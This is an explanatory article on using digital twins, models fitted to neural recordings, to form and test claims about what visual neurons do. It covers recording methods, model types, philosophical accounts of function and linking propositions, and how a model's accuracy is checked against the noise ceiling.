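# Using models fitted to neural recordings to form testable claims about what neurons do

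## Neurons, recordings and the models fitted to them

Neuroscientists who study perception record the activity of neurons while an animal looks at pictures or films. Many then build a fitted model, a set of equations or an artificial neural network whose parameters a computer adjusts until the output reproduces the recorded activity. A fitted model that stands in for particular recorded neurons is called a digital twin. Researchers run experiments on the model (*in silico*) and use the results to form a functional claim, meaning a claim about what a neuron responds to, computes, or contributes to a circuit or to behaviour. They then test the claim on real neurons, ideally in the living animal (*in vivo*). Most of this work so far concerns vision.

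### Firing rates and the visual system

A neuron signals to other cells with spikes, electrical pulses that last about a millisecond. A neuron's spikes look much alike, so researchers mostly count them. The firing rate is the number of spikes per second within a short window. Researchers usually average it over several showings of the same stimulus, because the count is rarely the same twice. Spikes from an excitatory neuron make the cells it contacts more likely to spike, and those from an inhibitory neuron make them less likely to.

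Vision begins in the retina, the sheet of tissue at the back of the eye. Its photoreceptors turn light into electrical signals, which pass to bipolar cells and then to ganglion cells. Horizontal and amacrine cells carry signals sideways across the retina. The axons of the ganglion cells form the optic nerve. Each ganglion cell responds to light in one small patch of the visual field, called its receptive field. ON cells fire when the patch brightens, and OFF cells fire when it darkens.

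Signals from the eye travel through a relay in the thalamus to the primary visual cortex, or V1, where many neurons fire most for an edge at one orientation. Neurons in monkey area V4, further along the same route, respond to more complicated features such as curves and textures. A neuron's selectivity describes which stimuli raise or lower its firing.

### What electrodes and calcium imaging record

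An electrode close to a neuron picks up the voltage change of each spike. The equipment samples the voltage at least 20,000 times a second, so it can time each spike to within a millisecond. But one electrode picks up several neurons at once, so software has to assign each spike to a neuron by the shape of its waveform. This step, called spike sorting, misses some spikes and assigns others to the wrong neuron.

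The losses are large. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) reports on 699 insertions of Neuropixels probes, silicon needles lined with electrode contacts, in 139 mice. Sorting produced 621,733 units, many of which combined several neurons. Strict quality checks left 75,708 well-isolated neurons, an average of about 108 per insertion from 889 units. The team did not try to identify their cell types. The choice of electrode also matters. *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* describes Neuropixels recordings from monkey brain regions rich in face-selective cells, and reports a lower share of such cells than earlier studies had found with single tungsten electrodes.

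Calcium imaging measures spiking indirectly. Calcium flows into a neuron when it spikes, so researchers give the animal a gene for a protein that glows more brightly when it binds calcium, then film the glow with a two-photon microscope. They can record tens of thousands of neurons at once, track the same cells across days, and target a chosen cell type. The method rarely reaches deeper than a millimetre, and most studies take between 1 and 30 frames a second, which is too slow to time individual spikes.

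Brightness is also a poor measure of how many spikes occurred. In *Precise calcium-to-spike inference using biophysical generative models*, Broussard, Diana and colleagues (2026) triggered bursts of spikes in slices of mouse brain and measured how brightly several indicator proteins lit up. Ten spikes in quick succession gave about 20 times the signal of one spike with the indicator GCaMP6f, but only about three times with the newer jGCaMP8f.

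These distortions can change what a scientist would conclude about neurons. In *Reconciling functional differences in populations of neurons*, Siegle, Ledochowitsch and colleagues (2021) compared 41,578 imaged neurons with 11,030 recorded by electrodes, all from the visual cortex of mice that had watched the same stimuli. Both methods gave similar results for which stimuli neurons responded to most, but a larger share of neurons responded in the electrode recordings, and the responsive neurons were more selective in the imaging data. Electrodes tend to miss quiet cells or merge them with others, whereas calcium indicators reduce weak responses and exaggerate bursts.

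The gap can be much wider for responses that change over time. *A comparison of neuronal population dynamics measured with calcium imaging and electrophysiology* (Wei, Lin and colleagues, 2020) reports how many neurons changed their selectivity during a trial in which mice felt for a pole with their whiskers and later licked left or right. Electrode recordings showed such changes in 31% of neurons, while imaging at matched depths with a slow indicator showed them in 4 to 5%. Spike sorting probably doesn't explain the difference, since recordings from inside single cells, which need no sorting, gave 26%. Software that infers spikes from fluorescence raised the imaging figure to at most 18%. A model fitted to such data reproduces the distortion as well as the neuron's responses, so a claim about sharp tuning or fast changes has to allow for the recording method.

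### From a single filter to a network

The simplest model in wide use is the linear-nonlinear model, or LN model. It multiplies the light at each point of the image by a weight, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a curve that acts as a soft threshold. In the form that Sridhar, Vystrčilová and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling spatial contrast sensitivity in responses of primate retinal ganglion cells*, fitted to marmoset cells, the predicted rate at time *t* is

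$$r(t) = f\Big(\sum_s u_s\, h_s(t)\Big), \qquad h_s(t) = \sum_\tau v_\tau\, z_s(t-\tau)$$

Here $z_s(t)$ is the contrast of pixel *s* at time *t*. The weights $v_\tau$ combine the most recent frames into one, the weights $u_s$ describe the receptive field, and *f* converts the weighted sum into a nonnegative firing rate. Experimenters find the weights by showing a flickering random checkerboard and averaging the frames that came just before each spike.

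The LN model fails for many ganglion cells when the stimulus is a fine grating of black and white stripes that swap places twice a second. Half the receptive field brightens as the other half darkens, so the sum stays near zero and the model predicts no firing, but these cells fire at every swap.

A two-stage model repairs this by splitting the receptive field into subunits, each with its own small filter $k_i$ and its own threshold $g_i$:

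$$r(t) = F\Big(\sum_i w_i\, g_i\big(k_i \cdot s(t)\big)\Big)$$

Because each threshold acts before the sum, a darkening stripe can no longer cancel a brightening one. *Inference of nonlinear receptive field subunits with spike-triggered clustering* gives this arrangement a plausible counterpart in anatomy, describing the subunits of a ganglion cell as signals from the bipolar cells that feed it. It also notes that complex cells in V1, which tolerate small shifts of the stimulus, probably combine simple cells in a similar way. In *Inferring hidden structure in multilayered neural circuits*, Maheswaranathan, Kastner and colleagues (2018) found that a two-stage model predicted ganglion cell spikes 53% better than an LN model, using 40 minutes of recording from salamander retina.

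A model that resembles the circuit more closely does not necessarily predict better, though. Sridhar and colleagues also tried adding a single number to the LN model, the standard deviation of brightness within the receptive field. For most cells, this predicted responses to the random checkerboard better than the subunit model did, with correlations 14% higher on average for one common type, the ON parasol cell. The subunit model has many more parameters and would probably improve with longer recordings. The extended LN model can predict well even if nothing in the retina computes a standard deviation.

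Convolutional networks take the idea of stages further. Such a network slides the same small filters over every position in the image, which gives one map per filter, and later layers repeat the operation on the maps. Fitting a whole network to one neuron would take far more data than anyone can record. Klindt, Ecker and colleagues (2017), in *Neural system identification for large populations separating "what" and "where"*, got round this by letting all the neurons share the network and giving each neuron only a small readout of its own:

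$$\hat r_n = \sum_{i,j,k} c_{ijk}\, m_{ijn}\, w_{kn}$$

The shared network supplies $c_{ijk}$, the strength of feature *k* at position (*i*, *j*). The mask $m_{ijn}$ gives the location of neuron *n*'s receptive field, and the weights $w_{kn}$ give the mix of features that drives it. On a grid of 32 by 32 positions with 16 features, a separate mask and set of feature weights require 1,040 parameters per neuron, while a weight for every combination of position and feature would require 16,384.

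Sharing also reduces the data needed from each neuron, because ten neurons that compute the same thing at ten places provide ten times as much data about that computation as one. In simulations with known answers, Klindt and colleagues found that a network fitted to ten such neurons matched the accuracy of separate regressions for each neuron with less than a quarter of the data. Most later digital twins also fit one network to many neurons. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) applies this approach to monkeys. The later areas were harder to model, with 84% of the recorded V1 neurons passing the accuracy threshold but only 52% of those in V4.

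A neuron's response to a film depends on what came before, so a model of it needs memory. Recurrent networks provide this by carrying an internal state from one moment to the next. In the simplest form the state is $h_t = \phi(A h_{t-1} + B x_t)$, where $x_t$ is the current input, the matrices *A* and *B* hold fitted weights, $\phi$ is a fixed nonlinear function, and the predicted rates come from a readout of $h_t$. Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, combined convolutional and recurrent layers in a core fitted to about 66,000 neurons from eight mice, with running speed, pupil size and eye position as further inputs. They then kept the core fixed and fitted only the remaining parts, including the readouts, to new mice. With less than 30 minutes of recording, this reached a score that a model built from scratch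 needed more than an hour to reach. The score is a correlation divided by the noise ceiling, the best that any model could reach given how much responses vary between repeats. The recordings came from calcium imaging of excitatory cells at six or seven frames a second, so the models include no recorded inhibitory neurons and cannot capture fine timing.

Other models take recorded activity as an input and forecast a population's activity from its past. *OmniMouse* (Willeke, Turishcheva and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest such model for single neurons in the mouse, fitted to recordings of 2.3 million neurons from 73 mice. The model is a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, which compares moments in time directly instead of carrying a state forward. It can predict a second of activity from any mix of the film, the animal's behaviour, earlier activity and the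 simultaneous activity of other neurons. Accuracy kept rising with more data but levelled off as the model grew. A model may predict one neuron well from its neighbours even if they are not connected, because many neurons may become active together when the mouse is alert.

### Networks trained on recordings and networks trained on a task

All the models so far get their parameters from neural recordings. Other researchers first train a network on a task, such as naming the objects in photographs, without neural data. They then freeze the network, run it on the pictures that the animal saw, and fit a regression from the activity of its units to the firing of each neuron. *Predicting Single Neuron Responses of the Primary Visual Cortex* calls the first approach data-driven and the second task-driven.

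In the task-driven case, only the regression is fitted to the brain data. Ivanova, Schrimpf and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond linear regression*, call this regression the mapping model. They explain that researchers who compare networks usually keep it linear because a flexible mapping could turn the features of an early layer into those of a late one, and the comparison would then mean little. They add that the distinction becomes less clear once someone fine-tunes a task-trained network on neural data.

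The two kinds of network support different claims. If features learned for recognising objects also predict the responses of V4 neurons, that is some evidence that similar demands shaped both, which bears on why the neurons are selective for particular features. A network trained on the recordings cannot be used to explain this selectivity in the same way, because its features are whatever reduced the prediction error. However, it often predicts the responses more accurately. Wang and colleagues write that data-driven models are overtaking task-driven ones as large datasets become available, and accuracy matters most to someone who wants to run experiments on a twin.

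### Why researchers study a model at all

The main reason is limited recording time. In the mouse experiments behind *OmniMouse*, each still picture stayed up for half a second after a blank screen of 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, so an hour of recording fits about 4,000 pictures. A digital twin can process millions, and it can still be used after the animal dies, as Bai (2025) points out in *AI models of the brain could serve as 'digital twins' in research*. In the MICrONS project, anatomists cut up a mouse's visual cortex for electron microscopy after recordings that averaged 42 minutes each. Wang and colleagues can still run new films through a model of those neurons.

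Twins also allow comparisons that no laboratory could make in animals. *Decoding spatial and semantic information from large-scale visual cortical activity* (2026) describes running the twins of eleven separately recorded populations on the same 1,892 film clips, which total more than five hours. Together, the twins form a virtual population of 116,705 neurons, though every response in it is a prediction.

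A fitted model is also attractive because a researcher can read the response of every model unit (one computing element inside the model) to any stimulus, or delete a unit and see what changes. A microscope or a probe reaches only a small part of a real circuit. *From deep learning to mechanistic understanding in neuroscience* (Tanaka, Nayebi and colleagues, 2019) analyses a retina model with 10,368 units in its first layer, all open to inspection. Ivanova and colleagues describe running thousands of easy trials on the model to refine a hypothesis, then a few decisive ones in the animal. They add that researchers should trust the simulated experiments only if the model comes close to the noise ceiling.

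Even a very accurate model may compute its predictions differently from the brain. Tanaka and colleagues ask whether a deep network might match the retina's entire output and still be wrong about how the retina produces it. In *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction*, Lima, Beyeler and colleagues (2026) fitted eight networks to the same recordings from mouse V1, changing only the part that processes the image. Two of the networks predicted the neurons almost equally well, with average correlations of 0.527 and 0.533. The researchers then trained a simple classifier to identify which of eight grating orientations each network had been shown, using the network's internal activity. The classifier was right 78% of the time with one network and 61% with the other. The recordings alone gave little reason to prefer either network, a problem philosophers of science call underdetermination, so a claim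 about V1 based on one network's internal workings might not have held for the other.

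## Stating a functional claim so that an experiment can contradict it

"This neuron detects motion" could describe what makes the neuron fire or what the animal does with the firing. An experiment that refutes one reading may not refute the other, so before testing a hypothesis that came from a fitted model, a researcher has to decide what kind of claim it is.

### Five kinds of claim

Many neurons in the middle temporal area (MT), a region of monkey visual cortex, fire most for movement in one direction. To study them, researchers train monkeys to watch a patch of moving dots and report which way it drifts. They make the task harder by letting only some of the dots move together while the rest move at random. The table lists five possible claims about an MT neuron that prefers upward motion.

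| Kind of claim | Example | Observation that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The neuron responds to X | It fires more for upward motion than for any other direction | Another direction, at the same speed and contrast, makes it fire at least as much |
| It carries information about X | Its spike count on a single trial separates upward from downward motion better than chance | Over many trials, the best possible guess from the spike count is right only half the time |
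| Later stages use that information | Its firing, with that of similar cells, sways the monkey's decision | Changing the firing of these cells, while the dots stay the same, leaves the choices unchanged |
| It performs a given operation in a circuit | It adds its signal to an "up" total, which a later stage compares with a "down" total | Choices follow the single most sensitive cell, whatever the other cells do |
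| It serves a given behaviour | The monkey relies on cells like this one to judge which way things move | The monkey judges direction just as well while the cells are silent |

Evidence for the claim in one row does not establish the claim in the next. Suppose upward motion evokes 12 spikes on average and downward motion 11, with a standard deviation of 5 in both cases. With enough trials, a researcher could show that the neuron prefers upward motion. Yet someone who saw only the spike count from one trial would guess the direction correctly about 54% of the time, barely better than chance. A neuron can also carry information about a stimulus that it hardly responds to. For example, if a cell fires for every stimulus except upward motion, an observer can infer upward motion from the absence of spikes.

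The last three rows concern what happens after the neuron fires, so no recording of its preferences can settle them.

### Two meanings of "function"

The philosopher Robert Cummins argued in 1975 that the function of a part is what it contributes to some capacity of the system that contains it. The investigator chooses the capacity. The heart's function is to pump if the chosen capacity is the body's ability to circulate blood, but the heart's sound also has a function if the chosen capacity is a doctor's ability to diagnose a faulty valve.

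Many philosophers and biologists find that definition too broad, and instead define a part's function as the effect for which natural selection favoured it. Selection favoured hearts because they pumped blood, and the sound they make is a by-product.

In a laboratory task, a neuron's function can differ between the two senses. An MT neuron may help a monkey earn juice by reporting the drift of dots on a screen, which gives the neuron a function in Cummins's sense. The monkey's ancestors never did this task, so the neuron's evolutionary function must be something else, perhaps to do with predators or swaying branches, and the dot experiment cannot identify it.

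An experiment on a fitted model can test claims about function only in Cummins's sense, and directly only for the model. If deleting a model unit makes the predictions worse, the unit contributes to the model's capacity to predict firing. Whether some neuron makes the same contribution in the brain is a further hypothesis. The model also contains no record of how the brain evolved. Even when a network trained to recognise objects predicts V4 neurons well, more than one evolutionary history could have produced the match.

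Many digital twins also cannot test claims about how a neuron's response is used. They usually model each recorded neuron as an output of the network, so no other part of the model receives its signal, and deleting that output changes nothing else. Such a twin can support a claim about what the neuron responds to, but it includes no later stage that could use the response and no behaviour to which the response could contribute.

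### From the neuron doctrine to linking propositions

Neuroscientists did not always distinguish these claims. *Single Units and Sensation*, published in 1972 by the physiologist Horace Barlow, summarized the relation between neurons and sensation in five statements that Barlow called dogmas. The first is that to understand the nervous system, one should study interactions between cells, not anything larger or smaller. The second is that the senses represent a stimulus as completely as they can with as few active neurons as possible. The third concerns how experience and development shape a neuron's trigger feature, the pattern that makes it fire. The fourth is that perception corresponds to the activity of a few high-level neurons, each of which represents something about as complex as the meaning of a word. The fifth is that a high firing rate represents high certainty that the trigger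 feature is present.

Under this doctrine, the first three kinds of claim are nearly equivalent. If a neuron fires most for X, then its firing signals X, and the animal perceives X as a result.

A linking proposition is a claim that a particular mapping holds between states of neurons and states of perception. In *Linking Propositions*, a 1984 essay that Noe and Thompson (2002) reprinted in *Vision and Mind*, the vision scientist Davida Teller complained that vision scientists relied on such propositions all the time but seldom wrote them down.

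The safest of them came from the physiologist Giles Brindley. If two stimuli send identical signals from the sense organs to the brain, they must produce identical sensations. With $\phi$ for the state of the neurons and $\psi$ for the perception, Brindley's proposition and its logical equivalent are

$$\phi_1 = \phi_2 \Rightarrow \psi_1 = \psi_2, \qquad \psi_1 \neq \psi_2 \Rightarrow \phi_1 \neq \phi_2$$

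The converse, that identical sensations imply identical neural states, does not follow. Two lights may affect the receptors differently and still look the same because a later stage discards the difference. *Linking hypotheses underlying Class A and Class B methods* (Morgan, Melmoth and Solomon, 2013) turns the original claim into a working rule that if we can tell two stimuli apart, the responses of at least one neuron must distinguish them too. Few neuroscientists would dispute this rule, but it doesn't identify the neuron.

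Scientists who do name a neuron usually rely on a much weaker proposition, which Teller called analogy: if the neural data look like the perceptual data, the neurons explain the perception. Teller's example was Mach bands, the illusory bright and dark stripes seen at the two ends of a smooth ramp of brightness. Some recordings from cat ganglion cells show peaks and troughs of firing in about the same places as the stripes. Someone reasoning by analogy would conclude that these cells cause the stripes.

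Teller raised three doubts. The match might hold for this one illusion but fail for the rest of brightness perception. The experimenters recorded one cell at a time while they shifted the ramp, which assumes that the retina contains a row of nearly identical cells. And the pattern would have to survive every later stage of the visual system, which Teller called the "nothing mucks it up" proviso. All three doubts apply equally when a digital twin's predictions resemble what people see.

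Teller's best-known argument is against calling a neuron a "detector" of whatever stimulus makes it fire fastest. A cone in the eye that absorbs light best at 570 nanometres can respond equally to a dim light at that wavelength and a brighter light at another. All the lights that produce the same output form an equivalence class, and the cone's output cannot distinguish them. Nobody therefore calls the cone a 570-nanometre detector, yet textbooks routinely called V1 neurons line detectors because, of the stimuli anyone had tried, an oriented bar made them fire fastest.

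Teller reported unpublished experiments by Peter Lennie and Anthony Movshon, who showed cats moving gratings at many combinations of orientation, stripe width and contrast. They found that quite different gratings could evoke identical responses from a neuron in the primary visual cortex. For example, a preferred grating at low contrast could evoke the same response as a less preferred one at higher contrast. The neuron's output alone therefore did not reveal the orientation, even though the neuron preferred one. A later stage would have to compare several neurons with different preferences to recover it, much as the visual system works out colour from three kinds of cone.

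Teller's 1984 analysis holds that calling a neuron a detector involves three assumptions that an experiment can check. Most stimuli must leave the neuron's firing unchanged. The few that do change it must resemble one another. Later stages of processing must respond only to whether the neuron fires, not to how fast. At the time, nobody could show a neuron enough pictures to test the first two assumptions properly. With a digital twin, a model fitted to the neuron's recorded responses, researchers can at least compute the predicted responses to a million pictures.

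### Parker and Newsome's criteria

The link from a neuron to what an animal perceives needs more than a list of stimuli. Parker and Newsome (1998), in *Sense and the Single Neuron*, wrote down what would count as evidence that a set of neurons plays a critical part in a perceptual judgement:

1. Researchers measure the neurons and the animal in directly comparable ways.
2. While the animal performs the task, the neurons fire differently for the stimuli it has to tell apart.
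3. These differences are reliable enough to account for the precision of the animal's answers.
4. When the same stimulus is repeated, chance fluctuations in firing predict the answer on each trial.
5. Direct interference with the firing changes the answers.
6. The firing does not depend on which movement the animal uses to answer.
7. Losing some or all of the neurons impairs perception, even if only slightly or briefly.

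The first criterion is hard to meet because an animal gives yes-or-no answers and a neuron gives spikes. Hartline and colleagues found an early solution in 1947, in experiments on the horseshoe crab. They flashed weak lights at the eye and counted a flash as detected if the neuron fired at least a set number of spikes (one, two or three). They could then plot the share of flashes detected against brightness, and the curve had much the same shape as the curve for a person reporting faint flashes.

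For the fourth criterion, researchers use a measure called choice probability. They show the same ambiguous dots repeatedly and calculate how often someone who saw only the neuron's spikes could predict the monkey's choice. Chance is 50%. Britten and colleagues found an average of 56% for MT neurons and about 70% for the best ones. A reliable estimate for an average neuron takes 100 to 200 trials.

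Vallbo and Johansson recorded from a touch fibre in a person's hand while pressing the skin by a hundredth of a millimetre, 30 times. The person felt 16 of the presses and the fibre fired on 17, and the two disagreed on only one trial. Parker and Newsome knew of no other recording like it and wanted to see it repeated before drawing strong conclusions.

An average of 56%, though low by comparison, is more than one would expect if the decision drew on a large pool of independent neurons, because each would then have little effect. The likely explanation is that neighbouring neurons fluctuate together. This also means that the measure can't show by itself that a neuron influences the decision, since a neuron with no influence could still predict the decision if its activity rose and fell with that of neurons that do influence it.

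Interfering with the neurons avoids this problem. In MT, cells that prefer the same direction of motion lie together in columns. Salzman and colleagues passed a small current into an "up" column while a monkey watched ambiguous moving dots, and the monkey chose "up" more often. When they moved the electrode 0.3 millimetres into a "down" column, the bias reversed. This is strong evidence for the third kind of claim, that later stages use the signal, but it applies to a column of cells rather than to any one neuron.

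Even so, Parker and Newsome concluded in 1998 that nobody had met all the criteria for a single task and set of neurons. A digital twin can help with the second criterion by predicting which stimuli a neuron's firing should distinguish. But the third and fourth depend on trial-to-trial variation, which a twin that predicts only the average response leaves out, and the last three must be tested in an animal.

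### From a causal effect to a mechanism

Meeting all seven criteria would show that the neurons matter for a judgement, but not how they contribute to it. Researchers who study artificial networks face the same problem. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) wrote *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* for people who try to explain a network's behaviour by its internal computations, and they draw on the history of neuroscience. The paper reports no new experiments, but it is useful because it separates steps that researchers often take all at once.

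Every inference depends on how someone measured the system. Choice probability, which measures how a neuron's firing varies with the animal's decision, is one example. Even a monkey that holds its gaze steady makes tiny eye movements, which shift the image on the retina. These shifts could change both the neuron's firing and the monkey's decision, so the two would vary together even if the neuron played no part in deciding. Because the dots on the screen are identical, the experimenter might attribute the effect to the brain. The recording method matters too. Electrodes showed neurons changing their selectivity during a trial, which calcium imaging mostly missed.

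Hu and colleagues also distinguish information that a system represents from information that it uses. Grootswagers and colleagues could read the category of an object, such as whether it was an animal, from activity across much of the human visual system, but only some of that activity predicted how people categorised the objects. A classifier trained on brain activity can pick up any regularity, including ones that no later neuron uses. The same is true of a classifier trained on a fitted model's internal activity.

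The effect of current in the MT column shows that the cells are causally relevant to the decision, but it doesn't establish their causal role, because several operations could produce that effect. The brain might add up the signals of many cells, or it might rely on the few most sensitive ones. Shadlen and colleagues compared these possibilities in a simulation that took recorded MT responses as input, including the fluctuations that neighbouring neurons share. They varied the pool from one neuron to 1,024 and required the simulated decisions to simultaneously match the monkey's threshold, how steeply its accuracy rose as the task got easier, and the choice probabilities.

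Adding up signals worked if each pool held at least 70 to 100 neurons, many of them rather insensitive, and if the decision stage added noise. A model closer to the few-sensitive-cells idea did noticeably worse. The modelling therefore turned "these cells matter" into the more specific claim that their signals are added up, and the rival model made a different prediction. The result still depends on how the team set up the simulation, and Parker and Newsome expected many of its details to need revision.

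Silencing neurons can also mislead researchers about their role, because the rest of the brain reacts to the loss. In zebra finches, switching off one song region disrupts singing immediately, but destroying it causes only a temporary deficit. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers first name the operation they think the neurons perform, then work out where and when an intervention should have an effect, which quantities should change, and which should stay the same.

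A list of roles doesn't explain how the parts depend on one another. For example, if two groups of cells both hold a planned movement in memory, either could be a backup for the other, or each could need the other to work. Li and colleagues separated such possibilities by silencing first one half and then both halves of a mouse's motor-planning cortex.

Finally, Hu and colleagues ask what stays constant when the conditions or the implementation change. For a fitted model, that means refitting it from another random start or with another architecture. Any feature that disappears belongs to one particular model, which may be true of the orientation signal in the two equally accurate V1 networks that Lima and colleagues compared. If the individual units change but a larger pattern persists, the researcher may have described the system at the wrong level and has to choose another.

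### Whether a single neuron is the right unit

According to Hu and colleagues, that choice of level is itself a hypothesis. There are serious reasons to think single neurons are the wrong level. Many neurons, especially in areas far from the senses, respond to mixtures of variables. In *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks* (2013), Rigotti and colleagues studied such cells in the prefrontal cortex, a region involved in planning and memory. They could still read task details from the population's activity after excluding the neurons that were individually selective for those details.

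A neuron can help identify an object's colour even if its average response to each colour is the same. Suppose a neuron fires 10 spikes when a red object appears on the left or a green one on the right, and 2 spikes for the other two combinations. Averaged over both sides, red and green each evoke 6 spikes, so a researcher who measured only its response to colour would classify it as unselective. But anyone who also had a neuron that signalled the side could work out the colour perfectly from the two responses, even though neither neuron could be labelled "red".

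If most neurons are like this, researchers should describe patterns across the population instead of searching for what each neuron "detects."

A short label can't describe a neuron with mixed selectivity, but researchers can still make testable claims about it. For example, the claim that a cell fires only for red on the left or green on the right would be refuted if the cell also fired for red on the right. The more variables a neuron mixes, the more stimuli a researcher needs to find the rule. Digital twins make it practical to test that many, and *Letting the neural code speak* argues that single neurons have looked less interpretable than they are partly because earlier studies tested too few pictures. It adds that its findings do not settle the debate. They come from visual areas V1 and V4, where the case for simple selectivity was always stronger than in the prefrontal cortex.

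The population view has its own unsolved problem, which Teller called the convergence dilemma and saw no comfortable way to avoid. If two neurons jointly determine what an animal sees, either their signals meet in some later neuron or they never do. If they meet, the brain may need a separate neuron for every possible perception. If they never meet, we have to explain how cells that do not interact can have a joint effect.

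Hu and colleagues suggest checking the levels above and below the one at which a result was found. A researcher who finds a selective neuron can test whether the population still carries the information without it, and one who finds a population pattern can test whether a few cells would suffice. The objection is strongest against claims about a neuron's effect on a decision, because that effect will usually depend on many other neurons, whereas what a neuron responds to can be a fact about that neuron.

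### Rewriting "this V4 cell is an eye detector"

*Letting the neural code speak* ran 1.2 million photographs through a digital twin of macaque V4. A language model summarised the 15 photographs predicted to drive one neuron most strongly as showing a prominent, high-contrast, eye-like feature. A short label such as "eye detector" would hide a lot about this neuron, though it would be a natural choice.

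The instructions for the language model call for concrete visual terms, such as "a glossy, dark spherical form with a bright specular highlight" instead of "an eye". These are rival descriptions, but in photographs they fit many of the same things, because an animal's eye is usually a dark, shiny ball with a bright spot on it. A researcher therefore cannot use the top 15 images to choose between them. Choosing requires pictures that fit only one of the descriptions, and a prediction made before the recording starts. The numbers below are illustrative.

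| Part of the claim | What it might be here |
|---|---|
| The cell | One well-isolated V4 neuron, the same one to which the twin was fitted, with a known receptive field |
| Stimulus range | Colour pictures of equal size and contrast, centred on the receptive field: shiny eyes, matt eyes without a highlight, shiny objects such as black marbles and wet berries, and matt objects |
| Measured quantity | Average spikes above baseline, from 50 to 250 milliseconds after the picture appears, over 20 showings |
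| Predicted value | Matt eyes evoke at least 80% of the response to shiny eyes, and marbles and berries at most 40% |
| Rival hypothesis | The cell responds to any dark, shiny ball with a highlight, so marbles and berries reach at least 80% and matt eyes at most 40% |
| Refuting result | Matt eyes fall clearly below 80%, or marbles and berries rise clearly above 40%, given the variation between showings |

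Both hypotheses could fail. If matt eyes and marbles each reached 60%, the neuron would probably be responding to some combination of shape and shine, and the researcher would need a new claim and new pictures.

The twin can help choose the pictures by finding those on which the hypotheses disagree most, but it can't replace the recording. *Letting the neural code speak* checked its descriptions only against the twin's predictions, and it warns that the captioning model, the image generator and the network inside the V4 twin had all learned from similar collections of photographs. Matt eyes are rare in such collections, so the twin may be least reliable on the pictures needed to tell the hypotheses apart.

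Suppose the neuron passes. The researcher can then say that it responds to eyes across this range of pictures, which is the first kind of claim. The word "detector" still promises more. Imagine that one picture in a hundred has an eye in the receptive field, and that the neuron fires strongly for 90% of those and for 5% of all other pictures. Then the chance that a strong response means an eye is

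$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.01}{0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.05 \times 0.99} \approx 0.15$$

So about 85% of the strong responses would be false alarms, even though the neuron clearly prefers eyes.

Teller's assumptions are also a problem for the label. A detector should not respond to most pictures, but only 39 of the 205 V4 neurons in the study responded mainly to a few images, by a cut-off that the paper calls pragmatic. The other 166 gave graded responses, and some pictures were predicted to push their firing below its resting rate. If the eye-like cell is one of these, its firing carries information about many pictures that contain no eye.

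A further claim is that later areas use the signal to find eyes. To test it, a researcher would have to train the monkey on a task that requires finding eyes, then change the firing of this cell and others like it while the monkey searches.

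## Checking a fitted model before reading anything from it

A digital twin might predict that the V4 neuron that responds strongly to eye-like pictures also responds strongly to a black marble. Before using recording time to test that prediction, a researcher should find out how accurately the twin predicts this neuron's responses, whether it stays accurate for unfamiliar kinds of picture, and whether a second twin fitted to the same data makes the same prediction. To support a claim about how the response arises, the researcher also needs to examine the model's internal activity.

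### Accuracy against the noise ceiling

Researchers usually score a model by the correlation between its predictions and the recorded responses to stimuli that were not used to fit it. The correlation is 1 when the two rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. No model can be expected to reach 1, because a neuron's response varies each time the same stimulus is presented. Schoppe, Harper and colleagues point out in *Measuring the Performance of Neural Models* (2016) that a correlation of 0.5 could come from an excellent model of a noisy neuron or a poor model of a reliable one.

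The noise ceiling tells these cases apart. Treat each response as a signal that depends only on the stimulus, plus noise that differs between repeats. Let *S* be the variance of the signal across stimuli and *V* the variance of the noise. Averaging over *N* repeats keeps the signal but shrinks the noise variance to *V*/*N*, so the recorded average has variance *S* + *V*/*N*. A perfect model predicts the signal exactly. Its covariance with the recorded average is *S*, because the noise is unrelated to the stimulus, and its correlation is therefore

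$$\frac{S}{\sqrt{S}\,\sqrt{S+V/N}} = \sqrt{\frac{S}{S+V/N}}$$

With *S* = 1, *V* = 4 and *N* = 10, the ceiling is $\sqrt{1/1.4}$, or 0.845. A model that scores 0.60 reaches 0.60/0.845, or 71%, of the ceiling. Squaring that ratio gives the share of the explainable variance that the model accounts for, about half. The raw score depends heavily on the number of repeats. The same model of the same neuron would score about 0.32 against the response to a single showing and 0.68 against the average response to forty.

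In practice researchers have to estimate *S* from the repeats:

$$\hat S = \frac{N \times (\text{variance of the average}) - (\text{mean variance of single repeats})}{N-1}$$

In the example, the average has variance 1.4 and single repeats have variance 5, so the estimate is (10 × 1.4 − 5)/9 = 1, which is the correct value. With few repeats the estimate is unreliable, and an estimate that is too low makes the model look better than it is. The formula also counts everything unrelated to the stimulus as noise. If a mouse runs during some repeats and the running changes its neurons' firing, that change lowers the ceiling, even though a model given running speed as an input could predict part of the change.

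An average over neurons can hide large differences, so a claim about one neuron needs the model's score for that neuron. *Using deep learning to reveal the neural code for images* (2017) reports a mean correlation of 0.56 for 355 neurons in the primary visual cortex, which is 66% of the ceiling of 0.851. Only 54 of those neurons came within 10% of the ceiling.

If the score is far below the ceiling, the neuron's real selectivity may lie in the part of the response that the model misses, so experiments on the model alone can't support claims about what the neuron responds to. Many studies deal with this by dropping poorly predicted neurons. *Letting the neural code speak* keeps neurons with a correlation above 0.4, without dividing by the ceiling. A neuron with a ceiling of 0.845 can therefore pass when the model explains only about 22% of its explainable variance. The filter also limits conclusions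 about V4 as a whole, because nearly half the recorded neurons failed it, and those may be the ones with the most complicated selectivity.

A model's predictions can correlate perfectly with a neuron's responses and still be wrong. Suppose a neuron fires 10 spikes for one picture and 2 for another. A model that predicts 5 spikes too many for every picture gives 15 and 7, which shrinks the neuron's preference from fivefold to about twofold without changing the correlation. Such errors matter for a claim about the size of a response, such as "marbles evoke at most 40% of the response to eyes", although Schoppe and colleagues regard them as minor because a simple adjustment fixes them.

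### New kinds of stimuli and new animals

Clips held out of the fitting usually come from the same film library as the rest, so a model can predict them well and still fail on other kinds of stimuli. An out-of-distribution test uses a kind of stimulus that was absent from the fitting data. *The Algonauts Project 2025 Challenge* (2025) describes a contest to predict human brain responses to films, in which such tests alone determine the winners. It argues that conclusions about the brain drawn from a model that generalises poorly may not apply beyond the stimuli used to fit it. Out-of-distribution tests can also separate models whose scores on ordinary held-out clips are nearly equal.

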